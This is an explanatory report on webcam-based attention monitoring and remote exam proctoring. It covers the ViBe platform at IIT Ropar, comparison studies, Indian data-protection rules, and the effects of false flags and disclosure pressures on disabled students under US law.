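ViBe is an online learning platform that monitors students through their webcams and microphones during ordinary lessons. If it detects a problem, such as a missing face, it interrupts the lesson video and may send the student back to an earlier point. A team at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Ropar, a public engineering institute in Punjab, developed it. In summer 2026, Indian undergraduates on an internship programme took their courses on it. Unlike lecture hall cameras, which film everyone, including students who object, ViBe asks each student for consent, but a student who refuses can't take the course.

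In *When Attention Guardrails Become Barriers to Learning*, Meenakshi V, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026) studied how the interns experienced the monitoring. They use "focus-monitoring" to mean checking on a learner by webcam and microphone during ordinary coursework, rather than an exam, and interrupting when the learner seems distracted. They disclose that they also developed ViBe, which gave them a stake in the results, though they report many unflattering findings.

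### A session on ViBe

Before the first video, a student gives the platform access to the camera and microphone, registers a photograph of their face, accepts a consent form and a "proctoring declaration", and enters full-screen mode. The platform also runs an "environment check", which can flag students before they have seen any of the course.

While the video plays, the software keeps checking that a face is in view, that it matches the registered photograph, that nobody else is in the picture, and that nothing blurs or blocks the camera. It also monitors the microphone for speech. If something seems wrong, a full-screen alert shows the student their own webcam picture and the reason for the interruption. The alert stays until the problem is resolved. If the problem lasts about two seconds, or if the software detects a second person or an unfamiliar face, the video pauses and returns to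 the start of the current segment. The software also saves a webcam snapshot of each flagged moment for an instructor to review.

The rest of the course is just as strict. Students can't skip ahead, a failed quiz sends them back to the video, and low scores can force them to restart a whole sequence. Meenakshi V and colleagues count these rules as part of focus-monitoring because students experience them together with the camera. They acknowledge that this could make monitoring look more burdensome than it is.

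Like other webcam systems, ViBe doesn't measure attention directly. Its snapshots also raise a privacy problem that the consent form can't solve, because software that reacts to a second face will take pictures of parents, siblings and roommates, who never accepted the form. Meenakshi V and colleagues don't report how long the platform keeps these pictures.

### What the interns said

The interns took a course on artificial intelligence that lasted about a week, followed by one on web programming. Meenakshi V and colleagues analysed written comments from 15 students who had left the first course and 36 who had gone on to the second. Neither survey mentioned monitoring, but both asked students to describe a study session on ViBe from start to finish, which would have reminded many of them of the camera. Eighteen of the 51 students brought up monitoring, seven who had left and 11 who had continued.

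Four of the 15 students who left gave monitoring, in this broad sense, as their main reason. Two of the four cited camera errors. The environment check had flagged one of them before the first video, and that student never came back. The other wrote that the video restarted whenever they moved their head. The remaining two objected to rules that were working as intended, the minimum score and the limits on how students could play a video. Eight others left for reasons unrelated to monitoring, such as lack of time or videos that wouldn't load.

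Of the 11 continuing students who mentioned monitoring, five only complained, four only praised it and two did both. One reported that the video restarted "even if i am drinking water". Another thought ViBe created a studious environment, but said it questioned their identity while they were writing notes. Among those who liked it, one said having to keep the video open prevented multitasking, and another said the monitoring kept students working "obediently".

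Two students who left also complained about the microphone, though it was not their main reason for leaving. Another student, writing in the platform's feedback tool, blamed a neighbour's noise for a video that wouldn't register as complete. The checks probably work worst for students from crowded homes, who are less likely to have a quiet room to themselves.

### The flags and the survey scores

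The platform's own records come from the web programming course and run from May to early August 2026.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Flags in the camera log | 14,529 |
| Students with at least one flag | 448 |
| Median flags per flagged student | 20 |
| Average flags per flagged student | 32.4 |
| Most flags for one student | 253 |
| Survey score for whether the checkpoints were worth it (1 to 5) | 3.64 |
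| Survey score for ease while monitored (1 to 5) | 3.72 |

All but one of the flags came from face recognition. The platform didn't log what the microphone detected, so nobody can count the interruptions caused by sound. If every flag produced a snapshot, as designed, ViBe took about 14,500 pictures of students, including 253 of one person.

The log doesn't show which flags were correct, and even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false flags if students are rarely distracted. The log also leaves out students who were never flagged and doesn't adjust for how long each student watched.

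In mid-June the developers made the face-matching test stricter. Of the flags, 18 date from before the change and 14,511 from after it, though part of the increase may have come from more students taking the course. Students who accepted the consent form in May agreed to a more lenient system than the one that later monitored them.

Up to 634 students answered each question in the compulsory survey. Both scores are somewhat above the midpoint of 3, so students as a whole didn't reject the monitoring. But the scores probably overstate approval, because the survey came at the end of the course and students who had already quit over the camera didn't answer it. Meenakshi V and colleagues also point out that an average above 3 doesn't prove that most students approved.

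The researchers could compare flag rates with survey answers for 103 students. Students who were flagged more often reported slightly less ease, but the correlation was weak (−0.13) and could easily be chance. One infuriating restart may matter more than a dozen brief alerts, or the sample may have been too small to show a link.

The study has other weaknesses, most of which Meenakshi V and colleagues acknowledge. One researcher sorted all the written comments. There was no comparison group without monitoring, so the study can't show whether ViBe drove more students away than it helped to finish. No ethics board reviewed the research, and the researchers relied on the consent students gave at enrolment to use platform records. Students could choose whether to fill in the two written surveys, but they had no separate choice about whether their flags were used for research, which an ethics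 board might well have asked for.

### What a restart costs

An earlier system handled interruptions much more gently. *IntelliEye* (Robal, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes software that ran for 74 days in an aeronautical engineering course on edX, a platform for open online courses. It treated learners as inattentive if their face disappeared while the mouse was still, or if they switched to another browser tab. Depending on the group, it then paused the video, rang a bell or flashed a red border. When a paused video resumed, it rewound by at most ten seconds.

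ViBe goes back to the start of the segment, which can cost far more. Suppose false restarts happen at random, *r* times per minute on average, and a segment lasts *L* minutes. The student needs *L* minutes in a row without a restart, so the average time needed to finish the segment is

(eʳᴸ − 1) / *r*

The table compares this with a rule that always goes back ten seconds. The segment lengths and error rates are hypothetical, because ViBe's log doesn't record restarts.

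| Length of segment | One false alarm every | Average time if the segment restarts | Average time if the video goes back ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 8.2 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| 12 minutes | 10 minutes | 23.2 minutes | 12.2 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 19.2 minutes | 6.4 minutes |

With full restarts, doubling the segment's length almost triples the time needed to finish it. A student whom the software misreads every three minutes needs more than three times as long as one it never misreads. If that student has a disability that involves frequent movement, the extra time penalizes them for it.

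The trouble when students drank water was also foreseeable. In earlier tests of face-tracking software, Robal and colleagues listed 50 things that people do in front of a laptop. They expected the software to lose the face when someone sipped from a cup while turning away from the camera. A designer who knows this can ignore short absences or keep the penalty small.

Meenakshi V and colleagues suggest replacing most restarts with a pause that the student can dismiss, and recording each dismissal for the instructor. They haven't tested this. It would save students time but create a list of suspected lapses that an instructor could later use against them. Rewinding ten seconds instead of restarting would save nearly as much time without requiring such a list.

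### Whether the interns could refuse

IntelliEye also let learners turn it on or off on a welcome screen before a video, either for that video or for all videos. They could change the setting later by clicking an icon in the player. It analysed the webcam picture on the learner's own computer and sent only usage logs to the researchers.

Most learners still declined the monitoring. Of the 2,049 with suitable equipment, 658 (32%) turned it on at least once, and only 35 used it in three or more sessions. Of the 938 who turned it off permanently, 379 gave a reason, most often not needing it (35%), a webcam that didn't work (22%) or privacy (17%). Those who used it adapted to it, since learners whose video paused had shorter lapses than those who only saw a red border. However, Robal and colleagues found no gain in learning.

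Students had to accept ViBe's consent form to watch a lesson, so their acceptance is little evidence of what they wanted. If ViBe had been optional, many might have left it off, as two-thirds of learners did with IntelliEye, especially since ViBe stores pictures and IntelliEye didn't. IntelliEye's low uptake doesn't prove that all those learners objected to the camera, since many simply saw no use for the tool.

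One can reasonably argue that the interns consented freely. They were probably nearly all adults, nobody has to do an internship, and courses often have conditions such as attendance. A student who dislikes the camera can learn web programming elsewhere.

The case against compulsory monitoring is stronger. Students had to complete ViBe's courses to continue in the programme and receive its certificates. Playback depends on the camera, so they couldn't refuse monitoring, or later withdraw consent, without giving up both. The course already used quizzes to check whether students had learned the material. The camera can confirm that the right person is taking a quiz, but that doesn't require watching students through every lecture. IIT Ropar could offer the same videos and quizzes without a camera, perhaps with a short supervised test at the end, so that students could give meaningful consent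 to the monitored version.

### The Melbourne experiment

Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, asked 132 students at Australian universities to imagine using this kind of software. Each participant watched six short videos of a system that detects when a student is struggling with a puzzle and either displays a hint or sends for the teacher. In two of the videos, the researchers didn't mention any sensing. In the other four, the system tracked the student's gaze or read emotions from the student's face.

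After each video, students rated 12 statements from 1 to 5. Half were about learning, such as whether the system would make it easier, and half about feelings, such as anxiety. In the table, higher scores are more favourable and 3 is neutral.

| Scenario | Learning | Feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Hint, no sensing mentioned | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| Teacher, no sensing mentioned | 3.09 | 2.26 |
| Hint, with sensing | 2.73 | 2.21 |
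| Teacher, with sensing | 2.29 | 1.70 |

Han and colleagues don't report effect sizes, but their figures are enough to calculate them. Sensing lowered the scores for both learning and feelings by about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. When one rating of a system with sensing and one of a system without it were picked at random, the rating without sensing was more favourable about 75% of the time, counting ties as half.

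Whether the system tracked gaze or read emotions made no detectable difference to how students felt, although Han and colleagues had expected them to mind gaze tracking less. Who responded to the student mattered a great deal. Students felt about as bad about a teacher arriving without any sensing (2.26) as about a hint that relied on sensing (2.21). They objected to disclosure as well as to the camera. Many wanted to decide for themselves when to ask for help, and 25 wrote about embarrassment or being judged by others.

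The experiment may exaggerate the effect of sensing. The videos with sensing always came after the two without, so students could compare them and guess what the researchers were testing. Tiredness may also have lowered the later ratings. And the students only imagined using the software. With real use, those who expected to hate being watched may get used to it, or may find it worse than they expected.

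The students also rated 18 possible concerns, giving the highest ratings to not being asked for consent and not being able to opt out. They then compared six broader concerns in pairs, picking the more worrying one each time. Each concern appeared in 660 comparisons. Students picked lack of choice about the technology 515 times (78%) and lack of control over private information 462 times (70%). They picked transparency, effective learning, accuracy and fairness between 36% and 41% of the time each.

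Han and colleagues analysed these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each concern a strength. The chance that a student picks concern *i* over concern *j* is

*sᵢ* / (*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*)

Lack of choice had a strength of 0.39 and accuracy had 0.08, so students would pick lack of choice over accuracy about 83% of the time (0.39/0.47). But the accuracy statement in this task described software failing to work out when students need help, not false flags. When the students rated concerns separately, they worried more about software misreading their behaviour and emotions than about it failing to notice when they needed help.

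### Why the two groups disagree

The 18 ViBe students who mentioned monitoring complained about errors, restarts and strict rules, but none objected to being watched in principle. The Melbourne students mostly objected to the sensing itself, and 78 of the 132 wrote that constant monitoring made them uncomfortable. One called it "horrible and dystopian" and talked about coming to class in a mask and sunglasses.

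Meenakshi V and colleagues conclude that discomfort with ViBe comes more from errors and harsh penalties than from surveillance. This fairly describes the comments they received, but the way they collected them makes it hard to conclude more. Students who couldn't accept a camera had good reason never to enrol, and those who left early were less likely to answer a survey. The researchers acknowledge this. The sample of 18 people was also small. If 15% of students objected on principle, a random sample of that size would miss all of them about one time in 20.

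The questions also differed. A student describing an ordinary session will naturally mention the restart that wasted their evening. The Melbourne students had to say after every video whether being observed was uncomfortable, which prompts people to think about observation. Each study's findings therefore tended to reflect what its questions led students to think about.

The situations also differed. ViBe checks whether the right person is in front of the screen, usually at home, while the Melbourne systems were said to detect what a student was attending to or feeling, in a class with a teacher nearby. A student may accept a check on their presence but resent a guess about their mood. ViBe's students had also already accepted the camera, so their practical concern was getting through the course, and complaining about the face detector's sensitivity might get it changed.

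The two results are compatible. Many students probably dislike being watched, and those who put up with it because they have to are then annoyed by the mistakes. Even in Melbourne, 58 students wrote about accuracy. One autistic student expected trouble because of unusual facial expressions and a lack of normal eye contact. Fixing ViBe's restarts would help the students who stayed but not anyone the camera had kept away.

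### What Indian law will require

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act dates from August 2023, but most of it wasn't yet in force when the interns used ViBe. The Act bans tracking children, monitoring their behaviour and targeting advertising at them, according to Mandal and Rishikaa (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*. A child is anyone under 18, although the government can lower the age for organisations that handle children's data safely. Organisations also need a parent's verifiable consent before they use a child's data. The penalty for breaking the rules on children is up to 2 billion rupees (roughly $20 million), according to the government's Press Information Bureau.

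On its face, the ban would cover nearly every system that tracks a pupil's engagement. But the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) exempt some organisations, including educational institutions, from both the ban and the need for parental consent. Chambers, a legal publisher, explains that these institutions may track and monitor children for their own educational activities or for the children's safety. Since schools use engagement detection for education, or say they do, the exemption could cover most of it.

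A separate ban on using data in ways likely to harm a child's well-being still applies to schools. A parent could argue that constant monitoring makes a child anxious, but would have to show that harm was likely. It is less clear whether a school's exemption covers a company that runs the software. It may if the company only follows the school's instructions, but a company that sells a learning app directly to families would find it harder to call itself an educational institution.

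If a person with a disability can't make legally binding decisions even with support, the rules require an organisation to get verifiable consent from their lawful guardian and check that a court or other authority appointed the guardian. The exemption for schools refers only to children's data, so it doesn't seem to remove this duty for adult students. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) reports a later government order on consent for children and people with disabilities.

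The ViBe students were undergraduates, so the ban on monitoring children would apply to few of them, if any. They would have to rely on the general consent rules. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Client Alert DPDP Bill 2023* (2023), a law firm's summary, states that consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous. Clifford Chance's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act* (2023) adds that consent covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose.

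These conditions would be awkward for ViBe, but IIT Ropar could reply that certifying that a particular student watched every minute requires some check on the student, and that the camera is the obvious one. Seeing a student's face is plainly unnecessary for teaching web programming. If a regulator let platforms define their purpose as narrowly as certifying attendance, a necessity requirement would be almost meaningless. The regulator would do better to ask whether the certificate needs to prove attendance at all, given that students also pass quizzes.

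IIT Ropar might not need consent. The Act allows some "legitimate uses" of data without it, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sets standards for public bodies that use data to provide a service or issue a certificate. As a public institute, IIT Ropar could argue that ViBe does both. Making that argument would at least be more honest than using a consent form that students can't refuse.

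The rules also require that withdrawing consent be about as easy as giving it. On ViBe, a student can presumably block the camera in seconds, but they then lose access to the lessons. Another rule requires organisations to keep personal data and logs for at least a year after using them, even if the person deletes their account. Read literally, it would require a platform like ViBe to keep a snapshot of a student drinking water for at least a year.

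The rules take effect in stages:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Definitions, and the rules for setting up the Data Protection Board, which will enforce the Act |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of "consent managers", services through which people can give and withdraw consent |
| 13 May 2027 | The main duties, including notices, parental consent and the ban on monitoring children, with its exemptions |

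DSCI, an Indian data security body, gives the last date in its *Insight Brief on DPDP Rules*. Sharma still gave that date in September 2026, in *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*. The interns finished too early to benefit.

Enforcement is behind schedule. The government invited applications for the Data Protection Board's chairperson and four members in May 2026 but had not settled the appointments by 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Verma (2026) explains in *DPDP Dilemma* that companies that want to become consent managers have to apply to the same board.

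## Students with disabilities and gaze tracking in remote exams

Remote proctoring uses a webcam and software to supervise students who take an exam off-site. It relies on many of the same signals as ViBe, such as whether the right face is in view, and often tracks eye and head movements too. A false flag can do more damage in an exam, where a student who leans out of the picture may be accused of cheating rather than having to rewatch part of a video, as may happen in ViBe. Remote exams spread quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, and complaints from disabled students followed. There is now more evidence about how gaze and movement tracking affects these students in exams than in ordinary lessons, though much of it is personal accounts.

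*Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes live proctoring, where a person watches during the exam, from recorded proctoring, where someone reviews the video later. In automated proctoring, software flags suspicious events for a person to check, and recorded exams can use software this way too. *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (Shih, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that helps proctors find the moments in a long recording when a test taker looks away from the screen. It saves them hours of viewing, but they still have to guess why the person looked away.

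### How the software defines normal behaviour

Proctorio, one of the best-known proctoring systems, flags "abnormal" head movement, mouse movement, eye movement, scrolling and typing, according to The Washington Post. It can also flag a student for finishing too quickly or too slowly. Many disabilities conflict with these rules. The examples below come mainly from *Ableism And Disability Discrimination In New Surveillance Technologies* (Brown, Shetty and colleagues, 2022), a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, and from INSIGHT Into Diversity's *Students Raise Concerns About Equity and Privacy of Online Exam Technology*.

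| Rule | Who may break it without cheating |
|---|---|
| Keep your eyes on the screen | Students with ADHD who look around the room, and students with low vision or involuntary eye movements |
| Keep still | Autistic students who stim (make repeated movements or sounds), students with tics, and those who can't sit for long |
| Keep quiet | Students who dictate their answers or make involuntary sounds |
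| Keep your face in view | Students who need the toilet or medication, and those whose faces the software recognises badly |
| Use no other programs | Students who rely on screen readers, magnifiers or dictation software |
| Work at a normal speed | Students whose condition slows them down |

A blind student may break several of these rules at once. They have no reason to look at the screen, they need a screen reader, and they can't see whether their face is in the picture. Brown and colleagues cite a study in which blind and low-vision people struggled to take selfies that face recognition software could use.

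Gaze-tracking software can identify "abnormal" behaviour by comparing each student with other students. Suppose students look away from the screen four times every ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of two, and the software flags anyone who looks away more than eight times. A student whose condition makes them look away ten times would be flagged in every ten-minute period, even if they took the exam honestly. The software could instead compare students with their own usual behaviour, which would stop it from flagging a constant eye movement. But it would need a record of how each student's eyes normally move, and that record could itself reveal the condition.

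### What disabled students report

Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed 16 students at American colleges who had recently taken a monitored online exam. All had official disability accommodations, such as extra time. One student leans towards the screen and clicks on a magnifier to read. She reached the maximum number of flags, and the live proctor ended her exam. When she explained, the proctor replied that flagging her was the procedure. She retook the exam with a more lenient proctor, who flagged her less.

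Another student needed to change a wet diaper but could not find a way to contact the proctor, and finished the exam without changing. A third, who has ADHD, tried to look straight ahead and keep still, but found it impossible and described having a panic attack. Seven of the 16 said the monitoring harmed their concentration.

Kwapisz and colleagues argue that anxious students fidget and look away, the software treats this as suspicious, and knowing that makes the students more anxious. This seems plausible, particularly as mental health conditions were the most common type of disability in the group. But 16 interviews can't show how common any of these problems are. The interviews also leave out students who never told their college about a disability and so had no accommodation to point to when the software flagged them.

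In 2021, the *Joint Resolution in Support of Abolishing the Use of Invasive Proctoring Software*, from the Student Government and Senate of College Councils at the University of Texas at Austin, reported survey answers from 828 students. About 39% of those with disabilities believed that proctoring software had wrongly flagged them at least once, compared with 21% or 22% of other students (the document gives both figures).

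The resolution doesn't say how many respondents had disabilities, but the overall figure of 23% allows a rough estimate. If a share *d* of respondents had disabilities, then

39*d* + 22(1 − *d*) = 23

so *d* is about 6%, or 49 people. Using 21% for the other students gives about 11%, or 92 people. Rounding makes both estimates loose. With groups of that size, the gap is probably too big to be chance, but the survey has other problems. Its sponsors wanted to ban the software, and students with a grievance had more reason to reply. It also measured what students believed, and many students never find out whether the software flagged them.

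Law graduates raised similar complaints about the bar exam. In July 2020 the National Disabled Law Students Association published concerns from 281 people, 260 of whom had registered for a remotely proctored bar exam, according to Washington Lawyer (2021). They objected to rules against fidgeting, touching one's face, looking away and leaving the camera's view. These complaints are good evidence of what the rules were, but they don't show how often the software enforced them wrongly.

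An approved accommodation does not always help. Courtney Bergan, who has low vision and other disabilities, had permission for toilet and medication breaks during the Law School Admission Test. Brown and colleagues report that the remote proctor refused to let her leave the camera's view. By the last section, Bergan was clicking through answers just to finish.

### The audit nobody has done

An audit would give firmer evidence than complaints, and one has been done for skin tone. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022) examined reports from the widely used system Respondus Monitor on about 357 students at the University of Louisville. The researchers took one exam from each of four science courses and sorted the students by skin tone from their photographs.

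| Skin tone | Students | Average flags per exam | Share of exam time flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 41 | 6.07 | 7.64% |
| Medium | 187 | 1.91 | 3.33% |
| Lighter | 129 | 1.19 | 1.56% |

The software flagged students with darker skin about five times as often as those with lighter skin. It was also more likely to recommend that an instructor review their recordings, and women with the darkest skin fared worst. Some flags were for internet problems, so the total doesn't measure face detection alone.

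The Louisville researchers didn't look at disability. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison of flag rates for students with and without disabilities, in exams or ordinary lessons. The Texas survey can't provide that comparison because it didn't use the software's records.

Auditing the software for bias against disabled students would be harder than auditing it for skin-tone bias. Researchers can judge skin tone from a photograph, but to identify disabled students they would need the college's list of students with accommodations, and most disabled students aren't on it. Suppose 20% of students have a disability, a third of them have told the college, and the software flags 40% of disabled students and 20% of the rest. The audit would find a rate of 40% for registered students and about 23% for everyone else, a gap of 17 percentage points instead of 20. That error is fairly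 small. A bigger problem is that registered students may have more severe conditions than other disabled students, or may already have some flags turned off.

An audit would also create a privacy risk by linking medical information to exam recordings. A college could reduce this risk by matching the records internally and publishing only totals.

Testing may have helped reduce other kinds of bias. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tests face recognition software, and Brown and colleagues report that its 2022 results showed significant improvements for women of color. Those tests didn't measure accuracy for disabled people, so companies could do well in them without knowing how well their software works for people with facial differences.

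*Using a Webcam Based Eye-tracker to Understand Students' Thought Patterns* notes that earlier gaze-based learning tools had focused almost entirely on students without conditions such as autism or ADHD. In 2025, *Using Webcam-Based Eye Tracking during a Learning Task to Understand Neurodivergence* still found few studies of how the gaze of students with such conditions differs from that of others. An engagement detector's accuracy on the DAiSEE dataset therefore gives a school little idea of how well it would assess an autistic student.

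### How uneven errors affect honest students

The formula for false flags shows why a difference in error rates matters. Suppose that 5% of students cheat, whether or not they have a disability. Suppose also that the software flags 80% of cheats, 10% of honest students without disabilities and 30% of honest students with disabilities.

| Per 1,000 students | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
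|---|---|---|---|
| Without disabilities | 40 | 95 | 70% |
| With disabilities | 40 | 285 | 88% |

An instructor who takes every flag equally seriously would suspect honest disabled students at three times the rate of honest students without disabilities. Human review should catch some of these mistakes, but a recording of a student looking away doesn't show whether a condition caused it, so the student may have to explain the condition to clear the flag.

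### Having to disclose a diagnosis

Jordan Berger, who has several disabilities, took the New York bar exam in 2020. She told Washington Lawyer that she had to ask a doctor to observe her fidgeting because she saw no other way to prove to the examiners that she wasn't cheating. A candidate without a disability wouldn't have needed to share any medical information.

Other students disclose their disability during the exam. One student whom Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed explains to the camera that they are fetching pain relievers, tells the proctor to check with the accessibility office, and sometimes also emails the instructor afterwards. Even if the student was happy to tell the accessibility office about the condition, they may not have wanted to discuss it with a stranger on a recording.

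Many students don't disclose their disabilities. About one-third of students who had a disability at college told their college about it, according to NCES's *A Majority of College Students with Disabilities Do Not Inform School* (2022), a press release from the US federal education statistics agency. BCcampus, a Canadian organisation that supports colleges, cites a 2025 analysis that put the figure at 15% for two-year institutions. Some students who don't disclose don't need help, others don't know that they can ask for it, and some fear the reaction. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, heard that some students faced reluctance from faculty when they asked for accommodations.

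Even students who have accommodations may not use them fully. A student named Huffman told Healthy Debate (2021), a Canadian health magazine, about holding back for fear of being accused of cheating.

A college can limit what it discloses about a student's condition. A proctor needs to know that a student may leave the room, but not whether the reason is Crohn's disease or pregnancy. The software needs even less information, since it only has to stop flagging a particular behaviour. However, a few people may still guess the diagnosis from an instruction to ignore one student's eye movements.

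### Revealing a condition nobody disclosed

Proctoring data can also reveal a disability that a student has kept private. An instructor may infer one just from seeing a list of flags for repetitive hand movements or a recording with a break every 20 minutes. CSIS's *Disability Discrimination and Automated Surveillance Technologies* warns that school monitoring tools can disclose students' disability status and wrongly mark them as threats.

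Researchers are also studying whether gaze data can separate neurodivergent learners from others. *Using Webcam-Based Eye Tracking during a Learning Task to Understand Neurodivergence* explains that this work has mostly been done in laboratories because research-grade eye trackers are expensive and need tightly controlled conditions. Ordinary webcams largely remove these obstacles. The researchers aim to understand and support neurodivergent learners, but any exam or lesson that tracks gaze by webcam collects similar data.

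A classifier that does well in a laboratory can do much worse in a classroom, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a study recruits 100 students with ADHD and 100 without, and its software labels 80% of each group correctly. The software flags 100 students as having ADHD, and 80 of them do. If a college then runs it on a lecture course of 200 students, 20 of whom have ADHD, it would flag 52 students, of whom only 16 have ADHD.

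| | Software says ADHD | Software says no ADHD |
|---|---|---|
| 20 students with ADHD | 16 | 4 |
| 180 students without ADHD | 36 | 144 |

The software now flags 52 students as having ADHD, exposing a real condition in 16 of them (31%) and attaching a false one to the other 36. In practice, its error rates would probably be higher too, because of poor lighting, cheap cameras, and students with more than one condition.

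None of this shows that proctoring companies diagnose test takers, but a company that keeps gaze data could run a new classifier on it years later, as researchers have done with old click logs.

Schoolchildren could face similar inferences from much simpler data. The U.S. Department of Education's November 2024 guidance, *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a hypothetical high school that buys software to estimate students' mental well-being from how often they ask for a hall pass. The software gives low scores to students who go to the toilet more often because they have digestive conditions, are pregnant or are menstruating. The school then pulls them out of class for compulsory meetings with a counsellor. Their scores are wrong about their mental health but may still hint at private medical information.

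### Whether an accommodation solves the problem

Proctoring companies say they can adjust the rules for disabled students. Proctorio's *Setting the Record Straight* says its settings can suit each test taker's needs. Proctor360, another vendor, recommends making these changes before the exam so that the system doesn't treat approved behaviour as a violation. Doing so would have helped the student with the magnifier.

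But an accommodation works only if the student discloses the disability, the college approves the change in time, and the proctor honours it. Most disabled students do not disclose. Students told Kwapisz and colleagues that their accommodations arrived late, failed to work with the software, or had to be requested again before every exam. In *Out of my control*, a survey of students in 11 science courses, Pokorny, Ballen and colleagues also report inconsistent conditions in remotely proctored exams.

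Proctoring software sometimes has no setting that accommodates a student's needs. The University of Wisconsin's *Honorlock*, a notice about another proctoring system, warns that restrictions on other programs may conflict with assistive technology. It adds that there is no known way, automated or human, to monitor a student who goes to the toilet during a remote exam, so the college has to either trust the student or refuse the break.

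An accommodation can even make the flags worse. Suppose the software wrongly flags a student at random moments, three times an hour on average, and ends the exam at the tenth flag. The number of flags then follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many random events happen in a given time.

| Length of exam | Average number of flags | Chance of reaching ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 6 | 8% |
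| 3 hours, with extra time | 9 | 41% |

The extra hour increases the average number of flags by half but makes the student about five times as likely to lose the exam. A limit based on flags per hour would avoid this. The student with the magnifier already tries to work quickly to reduce the number of flags and the footage her instructors review, which defeats the purpose of extra time.

Turning off gaze-tracking flags doesn't stop the camera from recording, so a student with an anxiety disorder may be just as distressed with the flags off. One student told the disability office that being watched made it hard to concentrate, and was able to opt out of video monitoring. This dealt with both the distress and the flags, but the student first had to explain the problem to the college.

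Colleges could instead turn off gaze and movement flags for everyone, so nobody has to disclose anything. They would lose some ability to catch cheats, but it is unclear how much. Kwapisz and colleagues say research hasn't settled whether online proctoring prevents cheating better than a placebo. Instructors do have reason to worry about cheating, since one interviewee said classmates openly admitted to using ChatGPT for their work. CU Denver's faculty guide, *Test Proctoring Software*, advises considering other kinds of assessment, some of which would need no camera.

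### What disabled students can gain

Remote exams help some disabled students, although the cameras do not. One student interviewed took a quiz while in hospital and said that people in her position would once have had to miss work or drop out. Others accepted monitoring in exchange for working from home, including one who said he had agreed to it "as part of the deal".

Proctorio also says its software has helped neurodiverse students. It cites Rom Delacroix, a nursing instructor at the University of Tampa who noticed that students with ADHD did better in exams with Proctorio. The company gives no numbers and mentions no comparison group. It attributes the improvement to a quiet place of the student's own choosing, which an unmonitored exam at home would provide too. Proctorio complains that claims of discrimination come from opinion, not research. That unfairly dismisses the interviews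 and surveys, but nobody has published flag rates by disability, and the company could help by releasing its own.

Hutchinson, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Examining the Examiners*, found that students in general were more accepting of every proctoring method than in 2020. They think this is probably because remote exams are convenient and students are increasingly resigned to losing privacy.

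Besides detecting cheating, gaze tracking might help neurodivergent students show what they know. In *Exploring the Viability of Using Eye Tracking* (2024), 66 neurodivergent college students played a physics game called *Impulse* while researchers recorded their eye movements. The gaze data helped predict how much physics the students knew. Students who find written tests difficult might welcome such an assessment, though the study doesn't show that it would be fairer than a written test.

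The privacy risk depends heavily on who controls the data. A student with ADHD may want software that detects when their attention has wandered and reminds them to return to the page. It could run on their own laptop, with an off switch, and without sending data to a teacher. IntelliEye came close to this design. An exam system uses the same signals but sends the result to someone who can fail the student. The European Union's ban on inferring emotions in education exempts medical uses, which could cover some assistive tools that infer emotions.

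### What US disability law requires

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 bans disability discrimination in programs that receive federal money, including public schools and most colleges. Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) applies to state and local governments whether or not they receive such money, and other parts of the ADA cover many private institutions. The ADA also requires organisations that run exams to provide accommodations in good time, so that the results reflect a person's ability rather than their impairment.

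Colleges and public schools have different duties under Section 504. Colleges must make the academic adjustments that a disabled student needs, but the student usually has to ask for them. Public schools must identify the children who need help and meet disabled children's needs as adequately as they meet other children's. A school pupil is therefore less likely to have to volunteer a diagnosis, but the school will hold more information about it.

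The Education Department's 2024 guidance applied these duties to proctoring. In its example, software tracks a college student's eyes and flags movements caused by her vision impairment. Her professor accuses her of cheating and fails her. She appeals and asks to take her tests without the software, but the university ignores the request and threatens to expel her if the software flags her again. The department's civil rights office said a complaint like this would give it reason to open an investigation. It didn't say the university had broken the law, since that would depend on what the investigation found.

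The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) asked for updated guidance in 2022, according to Government Technology's *Virtual Testing Puts Disabled Students at a Disadvantage*. The U.S. Department of Education has since formally rescinded the short-lived guidance and keeps the document online only as a historical record.

Section 504 and the ADA still apply. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Policy Watch* explains that withdrawing guidance doesn't change the laws behind it, and that courts may still find the old interpretation persuasive. The student in the example could file the same complaint today, but she could no longer cite a current federal document that describes her case, and she would have less reason to expect the department to act.

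Students who complain about racial differences in flags have lost more legal protection than students with disabilities. In 2026 the department dropped its rules against policies that unintentionally harm one racial group more than others, K-12 Dive reports. The Louisville results are evidence of that kind of harm. The change concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act and does not affect Section 504.

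Court rulings on proctoring and disability offer limited guidance. In *Gordon v. State Bar of California*, three disabled law graduates sued in 2020 because the bar wouldn't change its remote exam rules for them. One needed unscheduled toilet breaks, and another couldn't look at a screen for long and needed a paper exam. The bar told them to take the exam in person, despite the pandemic. To take it at home, they offered to accept more surveillance than other candidates faced, including a second camera on their workspace and a webcam scan of the bathroom before each use.

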